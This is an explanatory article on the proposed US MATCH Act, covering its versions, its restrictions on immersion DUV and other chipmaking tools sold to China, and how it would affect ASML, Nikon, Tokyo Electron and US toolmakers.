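# How the MATCH Act would affect ASML, Nikon and other chip equipment makers

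## Chipmaking tools and the export rules before the MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is a bill in the US Congress that would stop China from buying certain chipmaking machines and restrict the servicing of machines already there. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 as H.R. 8170. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim sponsor the Senate version, S. 4281. It had not become law as of early December 2026. Much of the burden would fall on companies outside the United States, especially ASML of the Netherlands and the Japanese firms Nikon and Tokyo Electron. The bill would add to export controls that the US, Dutch and Japanese governments have built up since 2022.

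### The machines and their makers

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a disc of silicon called a wafer and builds circuits on it one layer at a time. For each layer it repeats roughly the same cycle:

1. A deposition tool lays a thin film of material, such as a metal or an insulator, on the wafer.
2. A coating machine, known in the trade as a track, spreads a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist over the film.
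3. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask, which leaves an image of the circuit in the resist. The track then develops the image, much as a darkroom develops a photograph.
4. An etching tool cuts away the film wherever the resist no longer covers it.
5. Inspection tools look for defects and measure whether the new layer lines up with the one below.

An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. Five companies account for an estimated 80 to 85% of the market for the equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's report on an 11-month investigation into sales to China. ASML has about 83% of the lithography market. Tokyo Electron (TEL) and the US company Lam Research both sell etching, deposition and cleaning tools, and TEL also makes tracks. Applied Materials, another US company, sells almost everything except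 lithography machines and tracks. KLA, also American, specialises in inspection and measurement.

ASML's only real competitors in lithography are the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which are strongest in machines for older chips. Nikon also sells immersion machines, the type at the centre of the bill, but it is a much smaller supplier of them than ASML, as Sterling reported for Reuters in April 2026. Canon does not make immersion machines.

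### Immersion DUV and multiple patterning

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print depends on its optics and the wavelength of its light. The standard formula is R = k₁ × λ / NA, where R is the half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines) and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ accounts for the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

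The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). Dry machines have air between the lens and the wafer, which keeps NA below 1. The best dry lenses reach 0.93, for a theoretical resolution limit of about 52 nm. Immersion machines fill the gap with a film of water, which bends light more strongly than air does. NA can then reach 1.35, which lowers the limit to about 36 nm with the same light.

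Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Its resolution limit is about 10 nm, even with a numerical aperture (NA) of only 0.33. Only ASML sells EUV machines.

The number in "7 nm class" is a generation label, and no feature on the chip measures 7 nm. The chip's tightest wiring repeats about every 40 nm, which is a half-pitch of 20 nm. That is well within reach of EUV but far too fine for a single immersion exposure, so immersion machines print the layer in several passes, a technique called multiple patterning. In the simplest version, the fab splits the pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every second line at 80 nm spacing, which one immersion exposure can easily handle, then prints the lines in between. In another version, the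 fab prints coarse lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. Doing this twice gives four.

Each extra pass through an immersion DUV machine adds time because it requires more deposition and etching, and a small misalignment between passes can ruin the chip. Even so, TSMC of Taiwan made its first 7 nm chips with immersion DUV alone, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was producing chips at least that advanced for Huawei by 2023, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. ASML told the committee that immersion machines could reach 3 to 5 nm only when used with advanced deposition and etching tools, and that the yield would probably be too low to make economic sense.

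Governments wrote their export rules around the model numbers of ASML's immersion machines. The NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i are newer than the NXT:1970i and 1980i and line up successive exposures more accurately. The older two are still capable. Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines* quotes a product brief in which ASML recommends the 1980Di for multiple patterning at "advanced nodes".

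### US controls since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set the present system going with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule drew a line between advanced and ordinary chips. As the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2022) summarised it, a fab was advanced if it made any of these:

- logic chips (processors) at 16/14 nm or finer, or with non-planar transistors
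- NAND chips (storage memory) with 128 layers or more
- DRAM chips (working memory) with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less

BIS later replaced the DRAM test because chipmakers could pack memory more densely without shrinking the half-pitch. In the version the committee cites, DRAM is advanced if it has cells smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, holds more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or has more than 3,000 vertical connections through the die.

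Two kinds of control depend on these thresholds. The first is a countrywide control, under which more than three dozen types of tool needed only for advanced production require a licence for any buyer in China. The second depends on the fab where an item will be used. Under section 744.23 of the export regulations, BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, any item subject to US export law, however ordinary, needs a licence if the seller knows that it will help make chips at an advanced fab in China. If the fab is Chinese-owned, BIS applies a presumption of denial, meaning that it refuses the licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Plants in China that belong to US or allied companies get a presumption of approval.

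The fab-based control also covers servicing. Section 744.6 of the eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, requires a US company to get a licence before it installs, maintains or repairs even foreign-made equipment at a Chinese-owned advanced fab, again with a presumption of denial. It exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in certain friendly countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. An American engineer employed by ASML can therefore do this work without the licence that Lam Research would need.

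US exporters also need a licence to supply organisations on the Entity List. BIS added SMIC to the list in December 2020 and YMTC, China's main NAND maker, in December 2022. It added another 140 entities in December 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). A listing can still leave room for many sales. For SMIC, BIS at first applied a presumption of denial only to tools "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, and judged everything else case by case. The committee found that one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were returned or pending. The approved goods were very likely not advanced tools.

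In October 2023, BIS put more tools under control with *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which Mondaq interpreted as an attempt to catch up with new Japanese and Dutch restrictions. In December 2024, BIS used *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) to claim authority over many foreign-made tools that contain or depend on US technology. It largely exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, reasoning that their governments could control the tools themselves.

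*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports no substantive update to the US chip controls after December 2024. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half-owned by a listed one, but the government then delayed that rule, as *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes.

### Dutch and Japanese rules

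The Dutch government has never let ASML ship EUV machines to China. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for the NXT:2000i and its successors, according to a Reuters report published by XM as *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. Around the end of that year it partly revoked a licence for the 2050i and 2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). Chinese orders for those two models fell to zero in 2024.

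In October 2023 the US, acting alone, placed restrictions on selling the older 1970i and 1980i to a limited set of advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch took over the licensing on 7 September 2024. ASML, in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances. Sales could continue under the licence requirement, and they did. In *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, van Gerven (2026) described immersion exports that April as only partly curbed.

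Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The committee describes the Japanese and Dutch lists as similar to the US countrywide controls, and says both governments also restrict some specified tools depending on the buyer. Neither has adopted the broader US rule that covers every tool and service for a restricted company.

The table shows what was left open to a firm from each country just before the bill appeared.

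| Firm's home | Could sell to China | Could service in China | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tools outside the countrywide list, to unlisted fabs that make only older chips. Other sales needed a licence | Unlisted fabs that make only older chips. Chinese-owned advanced fabs needed a licence, with a presumption of denial | BIS and House Select Committee on the CCP (sales); eCFR (servicing) |
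| Netherlands | Dry DUV. Immersion DUV from the NXT:1970i upward under Dutch licence. No EUV | Installed machines, including those in advanced fabs | ASML and House Select Committee on the CCP (sales); van Gerven and ChinaTalk (servicing) |
| Japan | Tools outside Japan's control list, in most cases even to companies on the US Entity List | Installed machines, including those in advanced fabs | House Select Committee on the CCP (sales); ChinaTalk (servicing) |

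The servicing entries for the two allies are the least certain. ChinaTalk says both countries let their firms service tools in fabs known to make advanced chips. But CSIS describes "often discreet steps" by both governments to limit supply and service to such fabs, so practice may be stricter than the published rules.

### The two gaps

The controls have had some effect. The committee found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips, most of it at SMIC, has grown only a little since 2020, and that Chinese companies hold a low single-digit share of the world market for these chips. The bill's sponsors argue that the controls would have a much larger effect without two gaps in them.

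The first is the difference between US and allied rules. The announcement from the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), says that US allies "have not fully matched" US measures, and Ricketts complains there that this puts American companies last. Sales figures bear out the difference. In 2024 the three US toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time. TEL sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. (The committee counts two other US government lists besides the Entity List, and says that such sales were not necessarily illegal.)

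If sales to every company listed by February 2025 are counted, including sales made before the company was listed, the same data show that restricted Chinese companies provided 20% of Lam and KLA's combined worldwide revenue in 2024 and 19% of ASML and TEL's. The American firms were selling to much the same sort of customers, but before the government listed them. Matching the allies' rules to the American ones would therefore put toolmakers on equal terms, but would not by itself keep the tools away from the companies that Washington worries about.

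The second gap comes from controlling particular fabs and companies instead of the whole country. Most chipmaking tools are useful for both old and new chips, so a company that cannot buy a machine for its advanced fab can order one for an older fab and move it later. TrendForce's *U.S. Proposes to Tighten China Chip Tool Exports* (2026) gives the example of SMIC, where tools bought for older production lines ended up in plants capable of 7 nm-class chips. Chipmakers can also buy through a company that is not yet on a list. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, three chipmakers that the committee ties to Huawei, were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five big toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. BIS did not list them until December 2024.

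BIS knew about the problem. Its December 2024 rule treats each building as a separate facility, but BIS warns exporters that if an ordinary fab is physically joined to an advanced one so that production can run across both, they should treat the two as one unless they can show otherwise. This helps when a bridge connects the buildings, but does little to stop a chipmaker from trucking tools from one fab to another. US rules can require a licence for a change of end use or end user within China, so for American tools the weakness is mostly that such moves are hard to detect.

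The best evidence that Chinese buyers use this gap is their orders for the NXT:1980i, which nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, just as the newer models became unavailable. The buyers said the machines were for fabs making older chips, which may often be true, since the 1980i is well suited to 28 nm production. The committee writes only that China "could be diverting" some of them to advanced lines. It recommended controlling the 1970i and 1980i countrywide, regardless of which fab a machine is for, and the bill as introduced takes that approach to all immersion DUV.

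## What the bill would forbid toolmakers to do, version by version

The MATCH Act would restrict toolmakers in two ways. First, it would put a countrywide control on chokepoint tools, the machines and parts that China cannot make in volume at comparable quality. A toolmaker would need a licence to sell these to a Chinese-owned fab, and would probably not get one. Second, the bill would restrict sales of almost any equipment to particular plants in China, mainly those that make advanced-node chips. Both restrictions would also cover servicing.

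Dutch and Japanese companies would not face these rules at once. In every House version, the process runs like this:

1. The US Commerce and State Departments list the chokepoint tools and the plants.
2. From the day the bill becomes law, they press allied governments to adopt matching controls.
3. By a fixed deadline, they either certify to Congress that every allied country that makes chokepoint tools has adopted the controls, or name the countries that have not.
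4. The US imposes its own controls on exports from the countries it has named.

The US can lift its controls for a government whose own rules later catch up. If the US then finds that the government has materially weakened those rules, it has 60 days to restore the controls.

Baumgartner has put forward three versions of the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. He introduced the first, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) replaced that wording for a committee vote on 22 April. The *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 16 June, was a proposal to add the bill to the NDAA, the annual defence bill.

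| | House bill, 2 April | Substitute, for the 22 April vote | Defence-bill amendment, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools covered countrywide | All immersion DUV, cryogenic etch, through-silicon-via and cobalt deposition tools. Anything that already needs a licence for all of China. Presumptively, everything in export categories 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 | Everything in 3B001 and 3B002, and all immersion DUV through an altered 3B993.f.1. Anything that already needs a licence for all of China under a presumption of denial | Everything in 3B001 and 3B002, and all immersion DUV through an altered 3B993.f.1 |
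| Plants covered | Advanced-node plants. Any plant with past or present ties to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, a Chinese toolmaker or their partners | Advanced-node plants. Plants of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC under US restrictions on 1 January 2026. Plants of Chinese toolmakers | Same as the substitute |
| Sales licences | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing licences | Policy of denial | Licence required, with no policy of denial | Licence required, with no policy of denial |
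| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Waiver | One extension of up to 90 days | One extension of up to 60 days | One extension of up to 60 days |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Five years after enactment | Five years after enactment |

In all three versions, the agencies would add any other tool they find China cannot match. All three also exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

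A fourth version is in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the legislation, calls it "a stronger version" than the House committee's but does not explain the difference.

### Which tools

The April bill named four kinds of equipment. Immersion DUV machines were the most important to ASML and Nikon. Cryogenic etch tools cut at very low temperatures, which helps to make the deep, narrow holes in NAND memory. Through-silicon-via tools make the vertical connections through a chip that let manufacturers stack several chips. Cobalt deposition tools lay down cobalt, which chipmakers use in some of the finest wiring. The bill covered all of these "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up one exposure with another, and existing US rules use it to separate newer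 immersion machines from older ones.

The substitute drops this list and relies on categories in the US export regulations:

- **3B001** covers the production machines that the US already treats as most sensitive. They include EUV machines, the more accurate immersion DUV machines, and specified types of deposition, etching and other equipment.
- **3B002** covers specified equipment for testing and inspecting chips.
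- **3B993** covers a further group of tools that BIS added in December 2024. The part numbered f.1 is for immersion DUV machines whose overlay is too loose for 3B001.

The substitute takes only f.1 from 3B993 and removes one of its conditions, the overlay test in b.2. The remaining conditions are a light source with a wavelength of 193 nm or longer and the ability to print features of 45 nm or less. The regulations set k₁ at 0.25 in the resolution formula from the previous section, so immersion machines (about 36 nm at best) meet the resolution condition and dry ones (about 52 nm at best) do not.

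The altered category therefore covers practically every immersion machine, old or new, as the April bill did by name. Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a draft of the substitute on 16 April, also reported that it kept a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines. Dry DUV machines stay outside the countrywide control, so reports of a ban on all "DUV lithography" are too broad. ASML could still sell a dry machine to an ordinary Chinese fab, but not freely to a plant on the restricted list.

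For makers of other equipment, the substitute is much narrower. The April bill covered all of 3B993, including many deposition and etching tools, unless the agencies removed an item, whereas the substitute covers these tools only if the agencies add them. Some equipment on the April list stays covered because 3B001 includes several kinds of cobalt deposition tool. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* is therefore wrong to call DUV lithography the only countrywide prohibition left in the bill.

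The agencies could also restore much of what the sponsors took out. The substitute gives them 90 days to review which tools and components China cannot match. They must consider electrostatic chucks (the plates that hold a wafer in place), DUV light sources, optics, lasers and some power equipment. The rules favour a longer list, because to leave any of these off, the agencies must explain their method to Congress and certify that they have no information that contradicts the decision.

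The June amendment changes the test for that review. Under the substitute, a tool is a chokepoint if no Chinese product matches the one "sold by the global market leader". The June text compares Chinese products with those from the US and allied supplier countries. If a Chinese etching tool matched a mid-range Japanese model but fell short of the best one from Lam Research, the substitute would count that type of tool as a chokepoint. Under the June text, the agencies could argue that China already has a comparable product, though the text does not specify which foreign product they should use for the comparison.

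The June text also drops the clause that automatically covered tools, software and parts already subject to a China-wide licence requirement and a presumption of denial. Neither change affects immersion DUV, because the export categories remain a minimum for the agencies.

### Which Chinese plants

The April bill defined a covered facility very broadly. The definition included any plant in China making advanced-node chips, except existing foreign-owned ones. It also included any plant ever owned or controlled by SMIC, CXMT (China's main DRAM maker), YMTC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong or any Chinese toolmaker, and any plant manufacturing at the direction of one of these companies. Plants belonging to their affiliates were covered too, as were those of any company with a joint venture, research agreement or similar arrangement with them. Taken literally, the definition could have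 covered a company's own fabs because of a single research agreement with SMIC.

The substitute calls these plants key semiconductor manufacturing facilities and cuts the definition to three groups:

- advanced-node plants, with the same exception for existing foreign-owned fabs
- plants of the companies identified in section 5949 of the 2023 defence act, if US restrictions on end users or end uses applied on 1 January 2026
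- plants of Chinese toolmakers

The relevant parts of section 5949 cover SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The definition no longer mentions Huawei or Hua Hong, and the sponsors also removed an opening passage that had named 15 Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers as deserving comprehensive controls. Tom's Hardware reported of the revised draft that "five named Chinese firms also remain in the bill without modification", but the text of the substitute contradicts this. Freifeld, describing the 16 April draft, named only the three companies from section 5949.

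Any Huawei or Hua Hong plant that makes advanced-node chips would still fall under the first group, which covers such plants regardless of owner. The change matters most for the companies' plants that make older chips, which account for most of Hua Hong's business. The April bill would have restricted all equipment for those plants, but under the substitute they would mainly lose access to chokepoint tools.

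It is harder to say how much of SMIC the substitute covers, because SMIC runs many fabs for older chips alongside its advanced ones. The definition refers to any facility "of any entity" in section 5949 "that is restricted" by US controls. If "restricted" describes the entity, every SMIC plant could count, since SMIC is on the Entity List, but if it describes the facility, only the plants that already face restrictions would. Freifeld read it the second way, writing that the ban applied to facilities that Washington bars from using American tools. The difference could have a large effect on sales at a company such as Tokyo Electron, which sells equipment for both older and advanced fabs.

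### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea have large memory fabs in China, and TSMC has a fab in Nanjing. All three House texts exempt such foreign-owned plants from the countrywide control on exports and from the definition of an advanced-node plant, on two conditions. The plant must exist on the day the bill becomes law, and its owner and operator must be a company whose headquarters and ultimate parent are outside China and the other countries of concern.

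Under the bill, ASML could therefore keep selling immersion machines to Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing Chinese fabs, which could use them to make any kind of chip. Existing US licence rules would still apply to those fabs, with the presumption of approval described in the previous section.

A new foreign-owned fab would get no exemption, and an existing fab would lose its exemption if a Chinese company bought it. The texts do not specify whether a new building on an old site counts as an existing plant. If the agencies kept BIS's current building-by-building approach, a foreign chipmaker could upgrade its existing building but would have trouble equipping a new one beside it.

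The bill is also unclear about servicing. Its definition of countrywide controls excludes "exports" to these fabs but does not mention servicing. An ASML engineer might therefore need a licence to repair a machine that ASML could sell without one. The omission may be a drafting oversight, since the bill's stated purpose is to restrict Chinese production, but it appears in all three texts.

### Licences for sales and servicing

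The April bill set a policy of denial for sales licences, meaning the agencies would refuse them. The substitute and the June amendment soften this to a presumption of denial. The change may matter little for the most advanced Chinese fabs, where US companies already face the same presumption.

The wording is stricter for an ally that refuses to write its own rules. All three texts would require the US to impose controls "prohibiting" exports from that country to the restricted plants, covering any item the US can bring under its law. April's substitute and the later text expressly allow a licence system with a presumption of denial, but only for allies that write their own rules.

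The rules on servicing changed more. The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether in person or remote. Under the April bill, the agencies would have refused licences for this work at every covered facility and on chokepoint tools elsewhere in China, so even an immersion machine in a fab making older chips would have lost its maker's support.

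The substitute still requires a licence in both cases, but it no longer requires the agencies to refuse one. ASML could therefore maintain the immersion machines it has already sold if the licensing authority agrees.

How much room this gives toolmakers depends on a vague phrase. Each year, the agencies must certify that US or allied authorities judge servicing applications "under the same standard". That could mean allied companies should face the standard American ones already do, which is a presumption of denial at Chinese-owned advanced fabs. It could also mean the presumption of denial that the preceding paragraph of the bill sets for sales. More generously, it could mean any standard that the US and its allies share. The sponsors have removed the automatic refusal without guaranteeing licences.

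The June text may have a gap in the other direction. To pass the test at the deadline, an ally must have licensing rules for exports and transfers of ordinary items to the restricted plants. The test covers servicing only for chokepoint tools, through the definition of countrywide controls. An ally might therefore pass without restricting repairs to an ordinary item such as a dry DUV machine at SMIC, even though US diplomats would have asked for that restriction and the annual report to Congress would have to address it.

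### Deadlines and expiry

The substitute gives allies 240 days instead of 150. Because it also shortens the possible extension, the longest total wait grows only from 240 to 300 days. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the 240 days would end on 28 August 2027, and the full 300 days on 27 October.

Every version makes an extension hard to justify. The Commerce Department would have to certify that the extension serves national security and that an allied government is taking concrete, verifiable steps towards equivalent controls. It would also have to report what it has done to stop China from stockpiling tools in the meantime. Under the substitute, an extension also could not leave allied rules weaker in practice than American ones or harm the technology leadership of US companies.

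On 5 December, 葉 (2026) still reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that allies would have 150 days. That figure is out of date for the House texts. It could be correct for the Senate's stronger version if senators kept the original deadline, so it may still matter to companies planning deliveries for 2027.

The substitute also protects US toolmakers, in that nothing in it directs the agencies to impose controls on American companies alone if allied rules do not have the same practical effect. This is in some tension with another provision, which requires the Commerce Department to tighten US rules by the 240-day deadline. The substitute probably means that the department should bring American and allied companies under the new restrictions at the same time.

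All three versions expire five years after enactment. If an ally held out until the 240-day deadline, the mandatory US controls on its companies would last a little over four years. BIS could keep the same restrictions after that, because a 2018 law gives it separate authority.

### The path through Congress

Baumgartner introduced the House bill with five Republican and five Democratic cosponsors. Ricketts introduced the Senate bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, with Kim, Jim Risch and Democratic leader Chuck Schumer as cosponsors. It went to the Senate Banking Committee.

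The House Foreign Affairs Committee acted on the House bill within three weeks. Its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a vote of 36 to 8 on 22 April to send the bill to the full House. The committee took up 22 measures that day, most of them on export controls, and only two drew more votes against. Members adopted another Baumgartner amendment by voice vote, so the bill that left the committee may differ in places from the substitute in the table.

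The sponsors then turned to the NDAA, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for decades, so it can carry measures that might never get a vote of their own. Baumgartner wrote his June amendment for the House version. The House passed that version on 22 July, largely along party lines (Picon, 2026, *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*).

The House-passed bill probably did not contain the MATCH Act. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, so writing one does not guarantee a vote. The clearest evidence is a letter to House leaders from American Compass and two other conservative groups. The groups asked for the MATCH Act to be included in the final defence bill and noted that the Senate's text already contained it. They cited the House committee's vote in April but no vote by the full House. This evidence is indirect, but supporters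 would probably have mentioned a full House vote if they had won one.

Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report from 15 July that the senator reprinted, cites multiple sources as saying that a manager's amendment in the Senate would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill prepare for the full Senate to consider. Of the two AI chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track chips abroad to combat smuggling.

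The Senate's defence bill then stalled for reasons that had little to do with chips. Democrats had voted on 14 July against starting debate on the bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed bill with a version that had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee.

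Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for adding a group of chip bills to the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. The MATCH Act had been waiting in his committee since April. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that there were three bills, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and that Scott's was the last approval needed. These are presumably the same three bills as in July.

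The MATCH Act looked close to passage, but Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said it was too broad, needed changes and might have to wait until 2027, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December. Gallego still expected enough political support to continue restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. Given his objection, negotiators could either narrow the MATCH Act quickly enough to keep it in the defence bill or leave it out.

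If the MATCH Act has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse. Baumgartner and Ricketts would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress and take it through committee there. They could start from any of the existing versions or write another.

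## How US law could reach machines built in the Netherlands and Japan

US export law mainly covers goods that leave the United States or contain substantial American content. ASML assembles immersion machines in the Netherlands and Nikon builds them in Japan, so a machine shipped to Shanghai may never enter the United States. To control it, the Commerce Department needs a legal connection to the United States, such as an American part or a chip made with American tools. The April substitute in the U.S. House of Representatives provides several such connections and lets the department add "other methods".

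### After the deadline

Each ally counts separately, so the US could act against the Netherlands but not Japan. Once the agencies have named a country that missed the deadline, the substitute sets off these steps:

1. The Commerce Department writes rules that bring that country's machines under US law, or that restrict the American parts inside them. It has to do this, but the substitute sets no separate date for finishing the rules.
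2. When the rules take effect, BIS writes to the chief executive of each company that makes chokepoint tools or components, setting out the new obligations and the penalties.
3. From then on, a company that ships without a US licence breaks US law, wherever it is based.

The penalties come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and include criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a machine can cost tens of millions of dollars. BIS can also cut a company off from American goods. Companies would have trouble challenging the rules in a US court, because the substitute applies a section of the 2018 law that exempts export controls from most judicial review.

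Neither the Netherlands nor Japan could gain much by refusing to align if the other did. If Japan aligned and the Netherlands refused, US controls would cover ASML's machines and Japanese controls would cover Nikon's. Germany might also have to act, because the substitute classifies components as chokepoint equipment and directs the agencies to consider optics, and the German company Zeiss makes the lenses for ASML's machines.

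### How American the two machines are

The light in an immersion machine comes from an argon fluoride laser. ASML's main supplier of these lasers is Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013. ASML also builds some parts of its machines in Wilton, Connecticut.

Nikon makes more of its machine itself than ASML does, including the lenses, but it buys the laser. The two main suppliers outside China are the American company Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton, and Nikon has used both. A Nikon machine may therefore contain the same large American component as an ASML machine, or a Japanese one instead.

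Neither ASML nor Nikon appears to publish the American share of a machine's value. The best evidence for ASML is indirect and comes from October 2023, when BIS restricted sales of the NXT:1970i and 1980i by removing the minimum amount of US content that a machine needed to fall under US law. That rule would have had no effect on machines without any controlled American content, which suggests that these models contain some. The rule did not apply where the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list, which allowed the Dutch government to take back licensing in 2024.

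### The legal means, one by one

The **foreign direct product rule** applies US export law to items made abroad using US technology or software. The substitute covers items that are the direct product of US technology or software, and items made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. BIS used a rule of this kind against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in Taiwan.

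BIS already has a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools, issued in December 2024, but it exempts 33 countries. The substitute version of the MATCH Act suggests removing such exemptions. BIS could start by taking the Netherlands or Japan off the exempt list, though it would probably also have to extend the rule to older immersion models. ASML's machines would very likely be covered, since the company develops some of their technology in the United States. Nikon's are less certain to be covered because it does most of its design work in Japan. But "major equipment" can include test equipment, so the rule might reach Nikon's machines if its factory uses a test instrument built on American technology.

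A **de minimis threshold of zero** would bring a foreign-made machine under US law if it contained any controlled American content, such as parts. For most goods going to China, the usual rule applies US law only when such content exceeds 25% of the product's value. A hypothetical €60 million machine with €6 million of controlled American content, or 10%, would be outside US law under the usual rule but inside it under a threshold of zero.

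Only "controlled" content counts, meaning parts that would need a licence for China, so an ordinary American cable would not count. A Cymer laser probably would, and it certainly would if the agencies put DUV light sources on the chokepoint list. If it counts, the threshold would cover any ASML or Nikon machine with a Cymer laser. It would cover a Nikon machine with a Gigaphoton laser only if the machine contained some other controlled American part.

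The **chip clause** would close that escape route. It covers any foreign-made item containing a chip that is "presumptively" designed or produced, directly or indirectly, with technology, software or equipment under US jurisdiction. American companies supply much of the world's chipmaking equipment and most of its chip-design software, so nearly every modern chip qualifies, and lithography machines contain many chips. The word "presumptively" also seems to mean that the manufacturer must show that its chips are an exception.

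This clause has hardly any lower limit. Taken literally, it would let the US control a European air conditioner containing a microcontroller if the buyer were one of the restricted Chinese plants.

**Limits on American components** would not require BIS to claim jurisdiction over the whole machine. BIS could let Cymer export a laser to the Netherlands on condition that ASML does not put it in a machine for a Chinese-owned fab. Foreign governments would find this harder to contest, because few dispute that a country can control goods made on its territory. The limits would also affect servicing, since worn laser parts need replacing. But they would affect ASML's machines much more than a Nikon machine with a Japanese laser, so BIS could not rely on them alone if Japan also refused to cooperate.

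**General Prohibition 10**, an existing rule, forbids anyone to sell, use or service an item covered by US export law if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. The substitute suggests "clarifying" how this applies to servicing. If SMIC bought a machine for an ordinary fab and moved it to an advanced one without a required US licence, an ASML engineer who knew this and repaired the machine could break US law, even if the engineer were Dutch and used only German parts.

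The prohibition is less useful against machines that Chinese fabs bought and installed lawfully, because it depends on a violation. To reach those machines, BIS would have to use the substitute's separate rule requiring a licence to service equipment at restricted plants, or control the spare parts and software.

| Legal means | ASML machine with Cymer laser | Nikon machine with Japanese laser |
|---|---|---|
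| Foreign direct product rule | Very likely covered | Covered if US technology lies behind the design or major factory equipment |
| De minimis threshold of zero | Covered if the laser is a controlled part | Covered only if it has another controlled US part |
| Chip clause | Covered | Almost certainly covered |
| Limits on US components | Strong effect, including on spare parts | Little effect unless other essential parts are American |
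| General Prohibition 10 | Blocks servicing if the engineer knows of a related violation | Same, once the machine is under US law |

The chip clause is therefore the most dependable way to reach both companies. It also departs furthest from the usual principle that a country controls its own exports, and the allied governments are complaining about that departure.

### The Dutch and EU positions

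The Dutch government, which already restricts ASML's exports, objects to another country setting such controls but not to the controls in principle. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June to discuss the bill with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described him as "mainly irritated" after the talks.

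The Dutch government has since hardened its language. On 18 November, Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson had called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The Dutch object on grounds of policy as well as sovereignty. They prefer to judge licence applications case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), whereas the bill would have them presume against every sale of an immersion machine to a Chinese-owned fab.

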